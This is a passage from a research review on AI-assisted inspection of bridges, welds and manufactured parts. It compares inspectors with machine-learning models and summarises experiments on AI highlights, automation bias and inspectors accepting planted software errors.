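The researchers stopped two other parts of the trial after 11 inspectors because the inspectors were finding so few cracks. Inspectors who looked from the ground found 4% of the cracks, some of which were out of sight. Inspectors who looked close up found 11% of the cracks in unpainted weathering steel, where rust had gradually covered them.

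The main defect in concrete bridge decks is out of sight, where layers of concrete separate below the surface. One traditional way to find these delaminations is to drag chains over the deck and listen for a hollow sound. *Reliability of Nondestructive Evaluation of Concrete Bridge Decks* (Balakumaran and Behravan, 2025), a study for the Virginia Transportation Research Council, compared surveys that consultants made of one interstate bridge between 2015 and 2019 with 44 cores drilled from the deck. Ten of the cores confirmed a delamination.

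Of the two chain-drag teams, one marked four of the ten delaminated spots and the other marked one. Allowing for location errors of up to 12 inches raised the first team's count to seven and left the second team's at one. Three infrared surveys from moving vehicles marked none, one and two.

The first chain-drag team reported delamination under 11.6% of the deck in 2017, and the second reported 3.0% in 2019. Delaminations don't heal, so only repairs could have reduced the area, and those would have shown up as new patches. Balakumaran and Behravan suspect that the second team made mistakes when copying its field marks onto the drawings, because its map of patches, which are visible from the surface, did not match photographs of the deck. An AI that recognizes hollow sounds would not prevent such a copying error.

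This study compared commercial surveys and was not a planned blind trial, and it had only ten delaminated cores. A team that found four of the ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, and a team that found one could have a rate as high as 45%, so the difference between the teams could be chance. The deck may also have deteriorated between the earlier surveys and the coring. The researchers calculated that measuring a 90% detection rate to within five points would take 692 cores if a fifth of the deck were delaminated, which is too many to drill in a bridge that carries an interstate highway. They recommend testing contractors on mockups or pieces of demolished deck before awarding contracts.

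### Virtual flaws

Virtual flaws let engineers produce hundreds of known defects without making hundreds of cracks. Engineers scan a real crack in one block, extract its signal from the recording, and insert the signal into a recording of a flaw-free weld. They can insert the same signal in many places, against different background noise, and make the echo weaker. They then send out data files instead of steel blocks.

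All participants in a virtual trial read the same scan, so the trial does not measure differences in how teams acquire data, which may have been a large part of the differences in PARENT. Differences between participants can come only from how they read the data, which is the step most AI aids are meant to improve.

*Virtual round robin 2* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and Siljama, 2023) describes two such trials on dissimilar metal welds. In the first, in 2019 and 2020, participants returned 18 sets of results. To keep the workload small, the organizers supplied only one channel of data, a view of the weld from one beam direction, whereas a real inspection records many channels. They also had few source cracks and little flaw-free weld, so patterns repeated and may have influenced the inspectors' responses. Several laboratories later analyzed the results independently and reached different conclusions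 because they used different statistical methods.

For the second trial, in 2021 and 2022, the organizers wanted more realistic data and more small, difficult flaws. They took most of their source cracks from welded plates and inserted the signals into scans of a noisier weld from a Russian-designed reactor type, usually at reduced strength. The scans covered beam angles from 40 to 70 degrees, each at several sideways tilts. The files also took much more work to read. Participants downloaded 23 sets of data but returned only five.

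Those five inspectors found between 16 and 52 of the 65 flaws (the paper's results section gives the best score as 52, its discussion as 53). They made between 3 and 18 false calls, fewer than in the first trial, probably because the additional channels helped them rule out harmless echoes. Again, false calls and hits were not correlated. All five found the two flaws that the organizers had simulated on a computer, which supports the suspicion from the Purdue study that artificial flaws are easier to find.

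Three of the five also estimated flaw depths. Their estimates showed no relation to the true depths, though the organizers knew those only approximately. Estimates for the same physical crack varied widely when it appeared in different places.

### Why the inspectors missed flaws

A trial reading before the data went out best explains the misses. Tuomas Koskinen, one of the organizers, read an early version of the files without knowing where the flaws were. Although he had done the scanning himself, he found only 23 of 62 flaws and made two false calls. When his colleagues showed him each flaw he had missed, he agreed every time that it was a clear indication and that he should have found it.

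Most of the missed flaws appeared in only a few channels, especially those with extreme beam angles or tilts. Grain structure can bend the beam so that a crack reflects best in an unexpected direction. Analysts can merge all channels into one picture to save time, but noise from the other channels may then hide the crack. Koskinen looked at both merged and single channels, and apparently gave more attention to the central ones without intending to. The five participants had the same weakness and were liable to miss clear flaws in the outer channels.

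This suggests that many misses occurred because inspectors didn't look at the signals properly, and that they would have judged them correctly if they had. A program that examines every channel equally thoroughly seems well suited to preventing such misses. The organizers conclude that adding channels will improve detection less than expected as long as people have to read them all, and that AI could help analysts use the additional data.

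Koskinen's review is weaker evidence than it seems. His colleagues pointed only at real flaws, and he knew that they did. A clear indication is easier to recognize when you already know it is a crack. The organizers also removed or replaced some missed flaws that they considered too difficult, and afterwards every remaining flaw was recognizable once somebody pointed it out. The final set therefore contained few or none of the ambiguous signals that an analyst might look at and still dismiss, as analysts did for years at Palisades.

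### The model on the same files

Virkkunen and colleagues also ran the files through a machine-learning model that EPRI and Trueflaw had developed for inspections of similar welds. The model analyzes each channel separately, combines the results, and takes a couple of seconds per file. It found 64 of the 65 flaws and made 23 false calls, four of which coincided with a false call by an inspector. Only one inspector reported the flaw that the model missed. That inspector's mark was near the end of the indication and may have been a false call that happened to fall on the flaw.

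The model's score of 64 is well above the best inspector's 52, but part of that lead could come from a lower threshold for reporting flaws. The size of that part depends on how many false calls the best inspector made. The following estimates assume that impressions of flawed and sound places follow bell curves of equal width, and that there were 500 sound places where a false call could occur. If the best inspector made 18 false calls, loosening the threshold until there were 23 would raise detection from 80% to only about 83%. If that inspector made three, loosening it to the same 23 would raise detection to about 95%, close to the model's 98%. The weaker inspectors were so far behind that a looser threshold would probably not have closed the gap.

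The organizers warn against treating the result as a measure of what machine learning can do, partly because the trial may have understated the model's ability. The model expected several closely spaced scan lines, but the trial data had fewer, so the organizers repeated the same lines to make up the number. The repetition made random noise appear in a consistent pattern, which the model could mistake for a flaw.

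Other features of the trial may have favored the model. Some of the virtual flaws came from the same physical cracks that the developers had used to build it. The organizers expect this to have had little effect, because they had scanned the cracks with a different setup and the images looked quite different. But an inspector who had studied some of the test cracks beforehand would not count as blind. Trueflaw also created the virtual flaws. Inserting a signal may leave faint traces in the data that a model could learn to recognize, although the company used a newer insertion process meant to reduce them.

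The five inspectors were not representative. Most people who downloaded the files gave up after seeing them, so those who finished were probably more confident and experienced than average. If so, a typical inspector would have done worse and the model's lead would be larger. The flaws were also deliberately difficult, so the low human scores are weak evidence of how these inspectors perform on ordinary welds.

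### Tests of algorithms alone

Comparing software with inspectors is not new. Elen and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory reproduce an example from a May 2000 conference in New Orleans, in which a neural network classified ultrasonic signals from stress corrosion cracks. The US nuclear regulator now pays for such tests partly because the industry may soon run short of certified analysts.

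In PNNL's main test in 2025, the Trueflaw program found 92.5% of the flaws in a set of weld mockups. The figures imply that it found 37 of 40 flaws and made about 47 false calls. The conditions were favourable because the laboratory recorded its scans with the same procedure that had produced the program's training data, and it left out cast stainless steel, for which no suitable procedure existed. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks, and a few were machined notches.

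A certified senior inspector checked each mark against the known flaws. If several marks pointed to the same flaw, the inspector counted one as a hit and discarded the others without counting them as false calls. One example in the slides has six marks for two flaws, of which two were hits, three were repeats and one had no size. An analyst using the program would have to look at all six, so the published false-call figures understate how much checking the program creates.

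The newer version, which the developer delivered in mid-2025, found all 40 flaws. That score is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 93%, so the improvement for future flaws may be small. Because the newer version also made more false calls, the laboratory would have to compare the two versions at the same false-call rate to tell which is better at distinguishing cracks from harmless echoes. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* lists measures still to be reviewed, including probability-of-detection curves and tests of whether a model needs retraining for each site.

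Another experiment by Elen and colleagues shows why retraining might matter. They trained neural networks on saw cuts in a stainless steel plate and tested them on pipes. On one pipe, which contained both saw cuts and fatigue cracks, a network flagged 262 of 270 flawed samples and none of the 327 sound ones. On another pipe, which contained only fatigue cracks, a network trained on the same plate classified all 480 samples as sound, including the 128 flawed ones. Its accuracy was still 73% because the other 352 samples were sound.

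Adding altered copies of the training images, for example with more noise or a shifted position, improved the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a flawed sample gets a higher score than a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It ranged from about 0.6 to 0.98 without the altered copies and from 0.97 to 0.999 with them.

### What an aided inspector might have found

None of the inspectors in these trials saw an algorithm's marks. The second virtual round robin comes closest to a test of AI assistance because the inspectors and the model read the same files. But its results are consistent with very different outcomes for an inspector using the model. The table shows how many of the 65 flaws the best and worst inspectors would have found, depending on how they responded to correct marks on flaws they had missed. The counts assume that they kept their own findings and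 also missed the flaw that the model missed.

| Response to the model's correct marks | Best inspector | Worst inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | 52 | 16 |
| Accepts half of them | 58 | 40 |
| Accepts all of them | 64 | 64 |

If the worst inspector accepted all the correct marks, the difference between the two inspectors would disappear. If both accepted half, it would shrink from 36 flaws to 18. But an inspector who overlooks many flaws may also be worse at recognizing a correct mark, and would then benefit least from the aid despite needing it most. Scores from separate readings can't show which would happen.

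The effect of the model's false marks is just as uncertain. An inspector who made three false calls alone would still have three after rejecting every false mark, and up to 26 after accepting them all. Accepting every mark would be a defensible policy on these files, because 64 of the model's 87 marks (74%) were correct, counting one mark per flaw. In a real plant, the same amount of data might contain only one flaw. Only one mark in 24 would then be correct, and accepting every mark would be a poor policy.

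The separate scores also don't show what happens if inspectors search less carefully because they trust the model. On these files, that would have done little harm, because the model left only one flaw unmarked. But an inspector who checked only the places marked by the network trained on saw cuts would have found nothing in the second pipe.

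## Experiments comparing inspection with and without AI, and with different kinds of AI display

Researchers have to watch inspectors use an AI to learn whether they accept its correct marks and reject its false ones. A few groups have done this in controlled experiments, mostly with visible defects in photographs or video. Some compared people working with AI to people working without it. Others gave everyone AI and varied how it presented its findings, so their results show which display is better but not whether any of them is better than no AI.

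### Cracks on a robot's camera

Kim, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration*, had six people steer a wheeled robot around a small arena whose walls carried printed pictures of cracked and uncracked concrete. Each participant counted the cracks on the robot's camera feed in two three-minute runs, one with the plain feed and one with boxes that an AI model drew around suspected cracks. Half of them started with the boxes, and the researchers rearranged the pictures between runs.

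Average accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, and all six participants did better with the boxes. If the boxes made no difference, all six would improve by chance in only one of 64 such experiments, so the boxes probably helped. The size of the gain is less certain because participants reported a total count, in which misses and false calls can cancel out. Someone who spotted seven of ten cracks and mistook two sound pictures for cracked ones would report nine. The model had scored 81.6% on a separate set of images, but the researchers gave no score for it in the arena, so it is unclear whether the participants did better or worse than the model.

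With the boxes, the average rating for mental demand also fell from 7.8 to 3.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. Frustration hardly changed, because false marks and a slight delay in the display distracted participants from driving. They had to drive and search at the same time, so part of the gain may come from the attention that the boxes freed. An analyst who reads scans at a desk might gain less.

Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, simulated a drone inspection of a bridge with and without an AI that was 80% accurate. They recorded participants' gaze and physiological signals, and found that vigilance, mental effort and the efficiency of visual scanning can influence performance. Their main results concern what is associated with missed defects in each condition, not how much the AI changed detection.

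Two AIs with 80% accuracy can make very different errors. If half of the images show a defect, one AI could miss 40% of the defects and make no false calls, while the other could find every defect but make false calls on 40% of the images without defects. Inspectors who trusted the first AI would overlook the defects it left unmarked, and inspectors using the second might learn to ignore its marks.

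### Headsets that measure cracks

Augmented-reality headsets lay computer graphics over what the wearer sees. Sarlo, Gabbard and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Data Collection and Processing for Bridge Safety Inspections*, built a headset tool for bridge inspectors in Virginia that photographs a crack, outlines it with AI and measures it. They tested it on 20 students and two practicing inspectors, who documented five cracked areas of concrete girder. The researchers had chosen the areas in advance, so the results cover measuring cracks, not finding them.

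Students used five methods, from a tape measure and crack gauge to full automation, in which they only took a photograph and could retake it. They finished faster with full automation than with the tape and found it less demanding, but it underestimated the cracked area by about 2.5 square feet on average. The two methods in which the AI measured crack width had about 0.8 inches more error than the tape and gauge, and underestimated the width. Some of the girders had cracks up to 3 inches wide because engineers had loaded them until they failed, and the AI performed poorly on cracks wider than half an inch. Its errors on ordinary hairline cracks would probably be smaller.

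When participants could correct the AI's marks by hand, they measured areas about as accurately as with a tape measure. But this method was not significantly faster than the tape, and its crack width measurements were about 0.2 inches less accurate. Sarlo and colleagues consider such hybrid methods the best compromise, although their data give little reason to prefer this one to a tape measure.

The two inspectors were slower with the headset than with the tape, and they rated more automated work as more demanding, whereas the students rated it as less demanding. The researchers attribute this to the inspectors' years of practice with a tape. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but their results are a reason not to assume that professionals will benefit as students do.

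Three other inspectors from the state's transportation department then tried the tool on a concrete bridge in Roanoke. They found it easy to learn and liked having their hands free. It was so dark under the bridge that they needed a flashlight, and the AI outlined only the part of the crack that the flashlight lit. In *Bridge Inspection Using Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence*, Gabbard and Sarlo describe similar field tests with working inspectors in New Mexico. They conclude that the AI helps measure cracks from a distance but that full automation is of little use for now. They recommend that inspectors guide the AI and be free to skip it.

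Neither project tested whether inspectors find more cracks. The headset displays markers where earlier inspections recorded defects, which would help an inspector find a known crack again but could also pass on an old mistake, as earlier reports did at Palisades. *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence*, a project of California's transportation department (Caltrans), includes laboratory and field work on steel bridges. It targets fatigue cracks, which inspectors at Purdue often missed, and Caltrans plans to complete it in September 2027.

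### A score or a heatmap on circuit boards

The best evidence from professional inspectors comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers there to judge 200 photographs of circuit boards within 35 minutes. Twenty-eight of the boards (14%) had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. The workers averaged almost 14 years of experience.

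Each worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly chose some workers to also see a heatmap, a colored overlay on the parts of the board that the AI marked as abnormal. No group worked without AI, so the experiment measured what a heatmap adds to a score but can't show whether AI helped the workers.

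The table converts the published averages into numbers of boards per worker.

| | Defects found (of 28) | False calls (on 172 good boards) | Seconds per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score | 23 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 26 | 1 | 4.9 |
| AI alone, rejecting every score below 90 | 26 | 3 | |

The heatmap raised the detection rate from 82% to 93%. The standard error of this difference implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 18 percentage points. It also implies that detection rates among workers with the same display had a standard deviation of about 13 points, which is about as large as the difference between the two displays.

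Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. If they had rejected every board that scored below 90 and approved the rest, they would have found three more defects and made five fewer false calls. Senoner and colleagues had warned them that the AI could make mistakes but had not told them how rarely it made them.

The AI made five mistakes on the 200 boards, missing two defects and making three false calls. The percentages in the paper imply that workers with heatmaps accepted only four of the 130 wrong AI results they saw, while workers without heatmaps accepted 15 of 110. But the heatmap group missed about 51 defects in total. At most four of these were defects that the AI also missed, so at least 47 or so were on boards that it had correctly flagged. These workers matched the AI's detection rate because they found nearly all the defects it missed but dismissed about as many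 of its correct warnings.

Specialists call it disuse when people reject an aid's correct output. Workers with only the score dismissed 17 to 19% of the AI's correct warnings about defects, and those with heatmaps dismissed about 7%. This difference accounts for most of the heatmap's benefit. A worker who sees nothing wrong can learn from a low score only that the board may have a defect somewhere, while a heatmap shows where to look again.

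The researchers repeated the experiment with non-experts recruited online, and the heatmap raised their detection rate by 11.3 points, almost exactly as much as it had raised the factory workers'. Knowing the product seems to have mattered little, perhaps because everyone had a faultless board for comparison. Senoner and colleagues describe the heatmap as an explanation of the score, but it may have helped mainly by showing people where to look. A plain box around the same spot might have helped as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

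### Boxes around the wrong chocolate bar

The AI at Siemens was usually right, so that experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a highlight is wrong. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two laboratory experiments on this question at a university in Dresden, each with 30 volunteers. Participants had five seconds to decide whether a photographed tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Two thirds of the trays did.

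Before each tray appeared, participants got a message with the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". In one block of trials they got only this verdict. In another, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide exactly how it failed. Its verdict was correct for 80% of the trays. For one in ten trays, the verdict "faulty" was correct but the box was around a sound bar and the fault was somewhere else.

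The second experiment used only fractures, the hardest fault to see in the first. The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer.

| Type of tray | Share of trays | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, AI boxes the fault | 47% | 33% | 2% |
| Faulty, AI boxes the wrong bar | 10% | 29% | 54% |
| Faulty, AI misses the fault | 10% | 43% | 51% |
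| Sound, AI agrees | 23% | 3% | 2% |
| Sound, AI makes a false call | 10% | 10% | 7% |

Over all trays, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%. The test statistics imply a 95% interval of about 9 to 15 points for this reduction. Participants also answered faster, in 2.2 seconds instead of 3.4. With only the verdict, they made errors on more trays than the 20% on which the verdict was wrong. As at Siemens, many people overruled a correct warning when they couldn't find the defect themselves.

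A misplaced box, however, raised the share of faults that participants missed from 29% to 54%. To find out why, Müller and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements. With a misplaced box, participants searched the rest of the tray for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box. They looked at the faulty bar in only 54% of these trials, compared with 75% without a box. Most of the extra misses therefore seem to have come from not looking at the fault, rather than from looking at it and judging it harmless. Koskinen's misses in the second virtual round robin had a similar cause, although no AI had directed his attention.

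A few participants hardly searched beyond the box, a few searched thoroughly, and most were somewhere in between. When the AI missed the fault and showed no box, errors increased from 43% to 51%. This increase was not statistically significant, but 30 participants are too few to rule out real harm of that size.

The first experiment, which used six kinds of fault, found the same pattern with smaller effects. Correctly placed boxes cut errors by 14 points, compared with 31 in the second experiment, which used harder defects. Misplaced boxes added 10 points, compared with 25 in the second experiment. The faults in the first experiment ranged from air bubbles, which participants misjudged about 4% of the time, to fractures, which they misjudged 45% of the time.

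The first experiment also included trials without AI, which Müller and colleagues ran for a student project and left out of their analysis. As a result, neither experiment shows whether people do better with the AI than without it.

### What the designs can support

| Experiment | Participants | Unaided condition | AI alone | Share of defective items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 6 volunteers | Yes | Not measured in the arena | Artificial mix of printed pictures |
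| Dalilian and Nembhard | Participants in a simulation | Yes | Accuracy fixed at 80% | Simulated bridge |
| Sarlo and colleagues | 20 students, 2 inspectors | Yes, tape measure | Nearly, in the fully automated method | Every area cracked |
| Senoner and colleagues | 48 factory workers, plus online non-experts | No | Yes | 14%, above normal |
| Müller and colleagues | 60 volunteers in two experiments | Run once, not analyzed | Verdict fixed at 80% correct | 67%, far above normal |

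The only detection figures here that compare AI with no AI come from Kim and colleagues' experiment, which had six participants. The experiments support a narrower finding much more strongly, that people detect more defects when an AI shows where it suspects one than when it gives only a verdict. The detection rate rose from 82% to 93% at Siemens and from about 66% to 83% in the second chocolate experiment. The gain appeared among experienced workers, online recruits and students.

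The defects in these two studies were hard to spot but easy to recognize. A missing component is obvious next to a picture of a complete board, and a fracture stands out on smooth chocolate once somebody looks at it. Most of the flaws inspectors missed in the second virtual round robin were also recognizable once pointed out, so AI marks may help with those too. Neither study included a defect like the crack at Palisades, which analysts saw but attributed to geometry.

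Inspectors who do worse alone may gain more. Müller and colleagues review experiments on airport luggage screening in which marks helped most when the images were difficult or the screeners inexperienced. But the Siemens and online groups gained equally from the heatmap, so experience does not always affect how much inspectors gain.

The high prevalence of defects may have made the AI look more trustworthy than it would in a factory. At Siemens, 26 of its 29 warnings were correct, but if only 1% of boards were defective, nearly two in three warnings would be false. Workers who learned that most warnings were false might dismiss more of the correct ones, with or without a heatmap.

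Newer work does not always measure detection. *Can AI Help Explain AI* (2026) adds AI-written explanations to heatmaps like the one at Siemens and measures how well people think they understand the display and how much they trust it. Inspectors could feel more confident about a heatmap without finding more defects.

### The dispute over highlights

Supporters of highlights argue that people can check an AI's warning only if they know what prompted it. The Siemens results support this, since workers with heatmaps dismissed fewer correct warnings and accepted fewer wrong ones. Boxes also helped with false calls in the chocolate experiments. In the second experiment, boxes cut the time participants took to deal with false calls from 4.1 seconds to 3.1, without increasing errors.

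Critics reply that highlights also lead people to look less at unmarked areas. The eye movements in the chocolate experiments support this, as do three decades of earlier research on visual cues. In one radiology experiment that Müller and colleagues cite, closed circles around suspected tumors improved detection inside the circle more than broken outlines did, but made readers worse at finding tumors outside it. The next section describes an experiment with NDT trainees that used planted errors to directly test inspectors' reliance on a wrong aid.

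The two main experiments disagree less than they seem to, because the Siemens trial had little chance of detecting this harm. Its AI missed only two of the 28 defects, so even if every worker had overlooked both, the detection rate would have fallen by only seven percentage points. Müller and colleagues made their AI miss the fault or box the wrong bar on 30% of the faulty trays. Their participants also had only five seconds to search 81 bars for a small fracture, so looking at the box left them less time to search the rest of the tray. The Siemens workers had no time limit per board and could compare each one with a faultless board.

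How easily people can reject a wrong highlight also depends on what defects look like. A box around a smooth chocolate bar is obviously wrong, but in a weld scan, a box around a harmless echo from the weld's edge may look convincing. In Senoner and colleagues' second experiment, on chest X-rays, heatmaps did not help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 51% of its wrong results, compared with 58% for those without.

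*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* proposes software that marks cracks so that inspectors can spend less effort on exhaustive search and more on checking the marks. The algorithm rarely missed a whole crack in its test images, and the plan could work well if the same is true on real bridges.

In the second chocolate experiment, a correct box prevented about 31 misses per 100 faulty trays, and a misplaced box caused about 25. If participants kept responding in the same way, boxes would reduce total misses until roughly 55% of the boxes were misplaced. People would probably stop trusting the boxes well before that, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm.

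Such an average can hide worse detection of one type of defect, just as an aid can help inspectors find small cracks but make them miss more large ones. If an AI boxed air bubbles correctly but usually boxed the wrong bar when the fault was a fracture, inspectors could find more faults overall but fewer fractures. A plant's managers would need to know how often the AI misplaces its boxes for each type of defect.

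## Experiments on inspectors who follow a wrong aid

An aid can put a box in the wrong place, leave a defect unmarked, report one that doesn't exist, or give the wrong size. Psychologists studied how people respond to such errors in cockpits and control rooms long before inspectors used AI. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) applied their methods to inspection data.

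Her review contrasts misuse, relying on an aid when it is wrong, with disuse, such as the Siemens workers' rejection of correct warnings. Misuse leads to omission errors, in which an inspector misses a defect because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which an inspector accepts something false because the aid reported it. In one flight simulation she describes, people with an aid detected 59% of problems, while people without one detected 97%. Among those with the aid, 65% also made a commission error, although other information contradicted the aid. Disuse is just as common in some settings. In experiments with aids that detect military targets, between 55% and 84% of participants disused the aid.

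### Where the attention goes

Researchers used to study misuse of automation under two names. Complacency meant that people supervising a machine stopped monitoring it, as when a pilot no longer checks the autopilot. Automation bias meant that people accepted a decision aid's answer instead of searching for themselves. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap, and that in both cases people withdraw attention from the work the automation appears to be doing.

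Inspectors can gradually come to check an aid less, because checking takes effort and skipping a check has no bad consequences while the aid is right. When the aid makes a mistake, they may not look at the evidence against it, so they don't learn that it failed and have no reason to check more. Heavy workloads and reliable aids both strengthen this effect.

Another possible explanation is that people see the contradictory evidence but trust the aid more. If so, warning them that the aid can be wrong might be enough to prevent the error. The warning would help much less with people who never took in the evidence.

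Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tried to separate these explanations. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and had to identify its faults. Forty-two students had an aid that named each fault, and 14 had no aid. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

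Only seven of those 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had called up every reading they needed, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before. Those who followed the aid spent no longer than when it had been right, so they may have opened the displays without taking in the numbers.

In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the aid's wrong diagnosis and asked what the students had seen. Eleven had followed the aid. Six of them had not checked everything, and four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. The sample is small, but ten of the eleven fit the attention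 account.

Logging inspectors' work is an unreliable way to supervise them, because software can record that an analyst opened every image even if the analyst did not take in what the images showed.

### Seven planted errors

Bertović's experiment followed from a risk assessment for inspecting copper canisters that will hold spent nuclear fuel. The experts gave eddy-current testing a lower risk rating than other methods because software finds and measures the indications. The inspector checks the software's list and signs the report. Bertović wanted to know what inspectors would do if the software failed.

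Bertović recruited 70 NDT trainees with no experience evaluating inspection data and trained them for half an hour. She later excluded two who had got almost every size wrong. The trainees received seven images of welds containing 36 indications from real defects. The manufacturer had made these defects on purpose, so there were far more of them than in ordinary welds. Each image came with a report, supposedly from the software, that listed the position and size of every indication. In fact, Bertović had prepared the reports and planted seven errors in them. To check a report, a trainee had to open the image, zoom in on each indication and measure it by counting pixels.

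| Planted error | Number planted | Accepted on average | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect missing from the report | 3 | 1.75 | 58% |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 49% |
| False call | 2 | 1.07 | 54% |
| All errors | 7 | 3.79 | 54% |

Every trainee accepted at least one error. Screen recordings of 44 of them show that all 44 opened every image, but only 57% zoomed in on every indication and 39% measured every one. Trainees who accepted two or three of the missing defects had zoomed in and measured less often than those who accepted one or none, and the difference in zooming was about 1.6 standard deviations.

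These recordings fit the attention account but do not prove it. A careless trainee would check less and also overlook more defects, with or without an aid. Nobody assigned some trainees to check more than others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of checking from differences between the trainees.

Bertović varied what she told the trainees. Half read that the software's results were "almost always correct" and half that they were "not always correct", and both groups were told to check them. The two groups rated the software's performance about equally, so she concluded that the message had not worked and did not compare how many errors each group accepted. The trainees may instead have judged the software from their own experience with it, since its first error came at the second, fourth or tenth indication.

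Trainees who noticed an error among the first seven indications accepted 2.86 of the seven planted errors on average, compared with 4.12 for those who first noticed one later. Noticing an error early may have made trainees more careful. But part of the gap would appear even without that effect, because trainees who first notice an error late have usually accepted some already, and careful trainees are more likely to notice one early.

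Personality may also have affected whether trainees followed the aid's errors. Trainees who scored low on a risk-taking questionnaire accepted, on average, 2.41 of the four wrong sizes and false calls, while those who scored high accepted 1.66. The two groups did not differ on missing defects. The questionnaire's items agreed poorly with each other until Bertović dropped one, so this result needs confirmation.

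### What the trainees improved and what they spoiled

The trainees found some of the defects that the software had missed, raising the detection rate from 0.91 to 0.94. But they made the software's defect sizing worse, lowering the share of correct sizes from 0.94 to 0.86. Compared with the software alone, they left an average of about two defects unreported instead of three, but reported almost five wrong sizes instead of two.

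Much of this damage was to results that had been correct. About 71% of the trainees changed at least one correct size to a wrong one, and 15% made at least one wrong detection decision where the software was right.

Bertović doubts that distrust of the software explains the wrong sizes. The trainees had to leave out pixels that touched an indication only diagonally and use a spreadsheet to apply a different brightness threshold to each indication, so they could easily have made mistakes. One of her other experiments supports this. Trainees and researchers who measured ultrasonic indications with no aid got five or six of 34 sizes wrong, about as many as the trainees who had the eddy-current software. The trainees with the software may have replaced its sizes with their own measurements, made as accurately as usual.

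Forty-one of the 68 trainees both trusted the software too much, accepting at least two planted errors, and changed at least one of its correct results to a wrong one. The two behaviors were almost uncorrelated.

The experiment had no group without the software. Bertović relied on earlier studies, including one of mammography, which had shown that people make such errors with aids. Her figures therefore measure how often trainees agreed with errors, not whether the software helped or harmed them overall. Some might have missed the same three defects on their own. In the ultrasonic experiment just mentioned, people without an aid missed about one of 37 indications, a detection rate of 97%, compared with 94% for trainees using the eddy-current software. The images were different, so this is a loose comparison, but it leaves open the possibility that the software made detection worse.

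It is also uncertain how far these results apply to working inspectors. The software was wrong about 18% of the items, which is a lot for a product on the market, and inspectors might check more accurate software less. Experience might not make them better at catching its mistakes. Bertović cites a study of professional pilots in which the more experienced ones were less likely to notice problems that the automation had failed to report.

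### A second human inspector

Plants have long used a second person to catch errors. German nuclear rules, for example, require the plant owner and an authorized inspector to carry out manual ultrasonic tests independently. In other inspections, the second person often sees the first one's results. In two experiments with simulated ultrasonic data, Bertović tested for social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a task because they share it.

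The first experiment had 29 participants, mostly trainees, who searched the same 20 images twice. In one search they believed they were working alone, and in the other they believed a partner would examine the images after them. They detected and sized the indications about equally well both times. An experiment this small could have missed a modest drop in effort, and participants may have recognized the images and worked the same way both times.

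In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report that another inspector had supposedly written. Half of them read that this inspector had years of experience. Bertović planted nine errors in the report, and it contained four more because some of the reference sizes turned out to be wrong. Being told about the inspector's experience made no difference. Both groups detected more defects and made fewer false calls than the supposed inspector, but they made no fewer sizing errors.

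The imaginary inspector was probably too unreliable for participants to trust. About a third of the report was wrong, and most participants rated their own work as better. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier research had also found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner can even make people work harder. That study therefore gave second inspectors the marks of a scripted, highly reliable first inspector. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, used a reliable robot as the partner. One group searched circuit boards alone, and the other received boards that the robot had already inspected. Bertović's eddy-current experiment had no such unaided group.

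Bertović's results are therefore weak evidence that a second inspector keeps working hard when the first inspector is good. In an older experiment she reviews, students checking transcripts for 12 planted errors made more mistakes when they believed a reliable system was sharing the work than when they worked alone.

### How much a wrong aid costs

An aid's omissions harm the inspector only on defects that it fails to flag, and its correct marks can help with the rest. Suppose the AI flags a share s of all defects. The inspector reports a flagged defect with probability h1 and an unflagged one with probability h0. Defects that the AI flagged and the inspector reported make up s × h1 of the total, and those that the inspector found without a mark make up (1 − s) × h0. The aided detection rate D is the sum:

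D = s·h1 + (1 − s)·h0

Rejecting correct marks lowers h1, and searching unmarked areas less carefully lowers h0. The table uses invented values of h1 = 0.95 and h0 = 0.40 for an inspector who detects 70% of defects without the AI.

| AI's detection rate (s) | Flagged and reported | Unflagged but reported | Aided rate (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.200 | 0.675 |
| 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.120 | 0.785 |
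| 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.040 | 0.895 |

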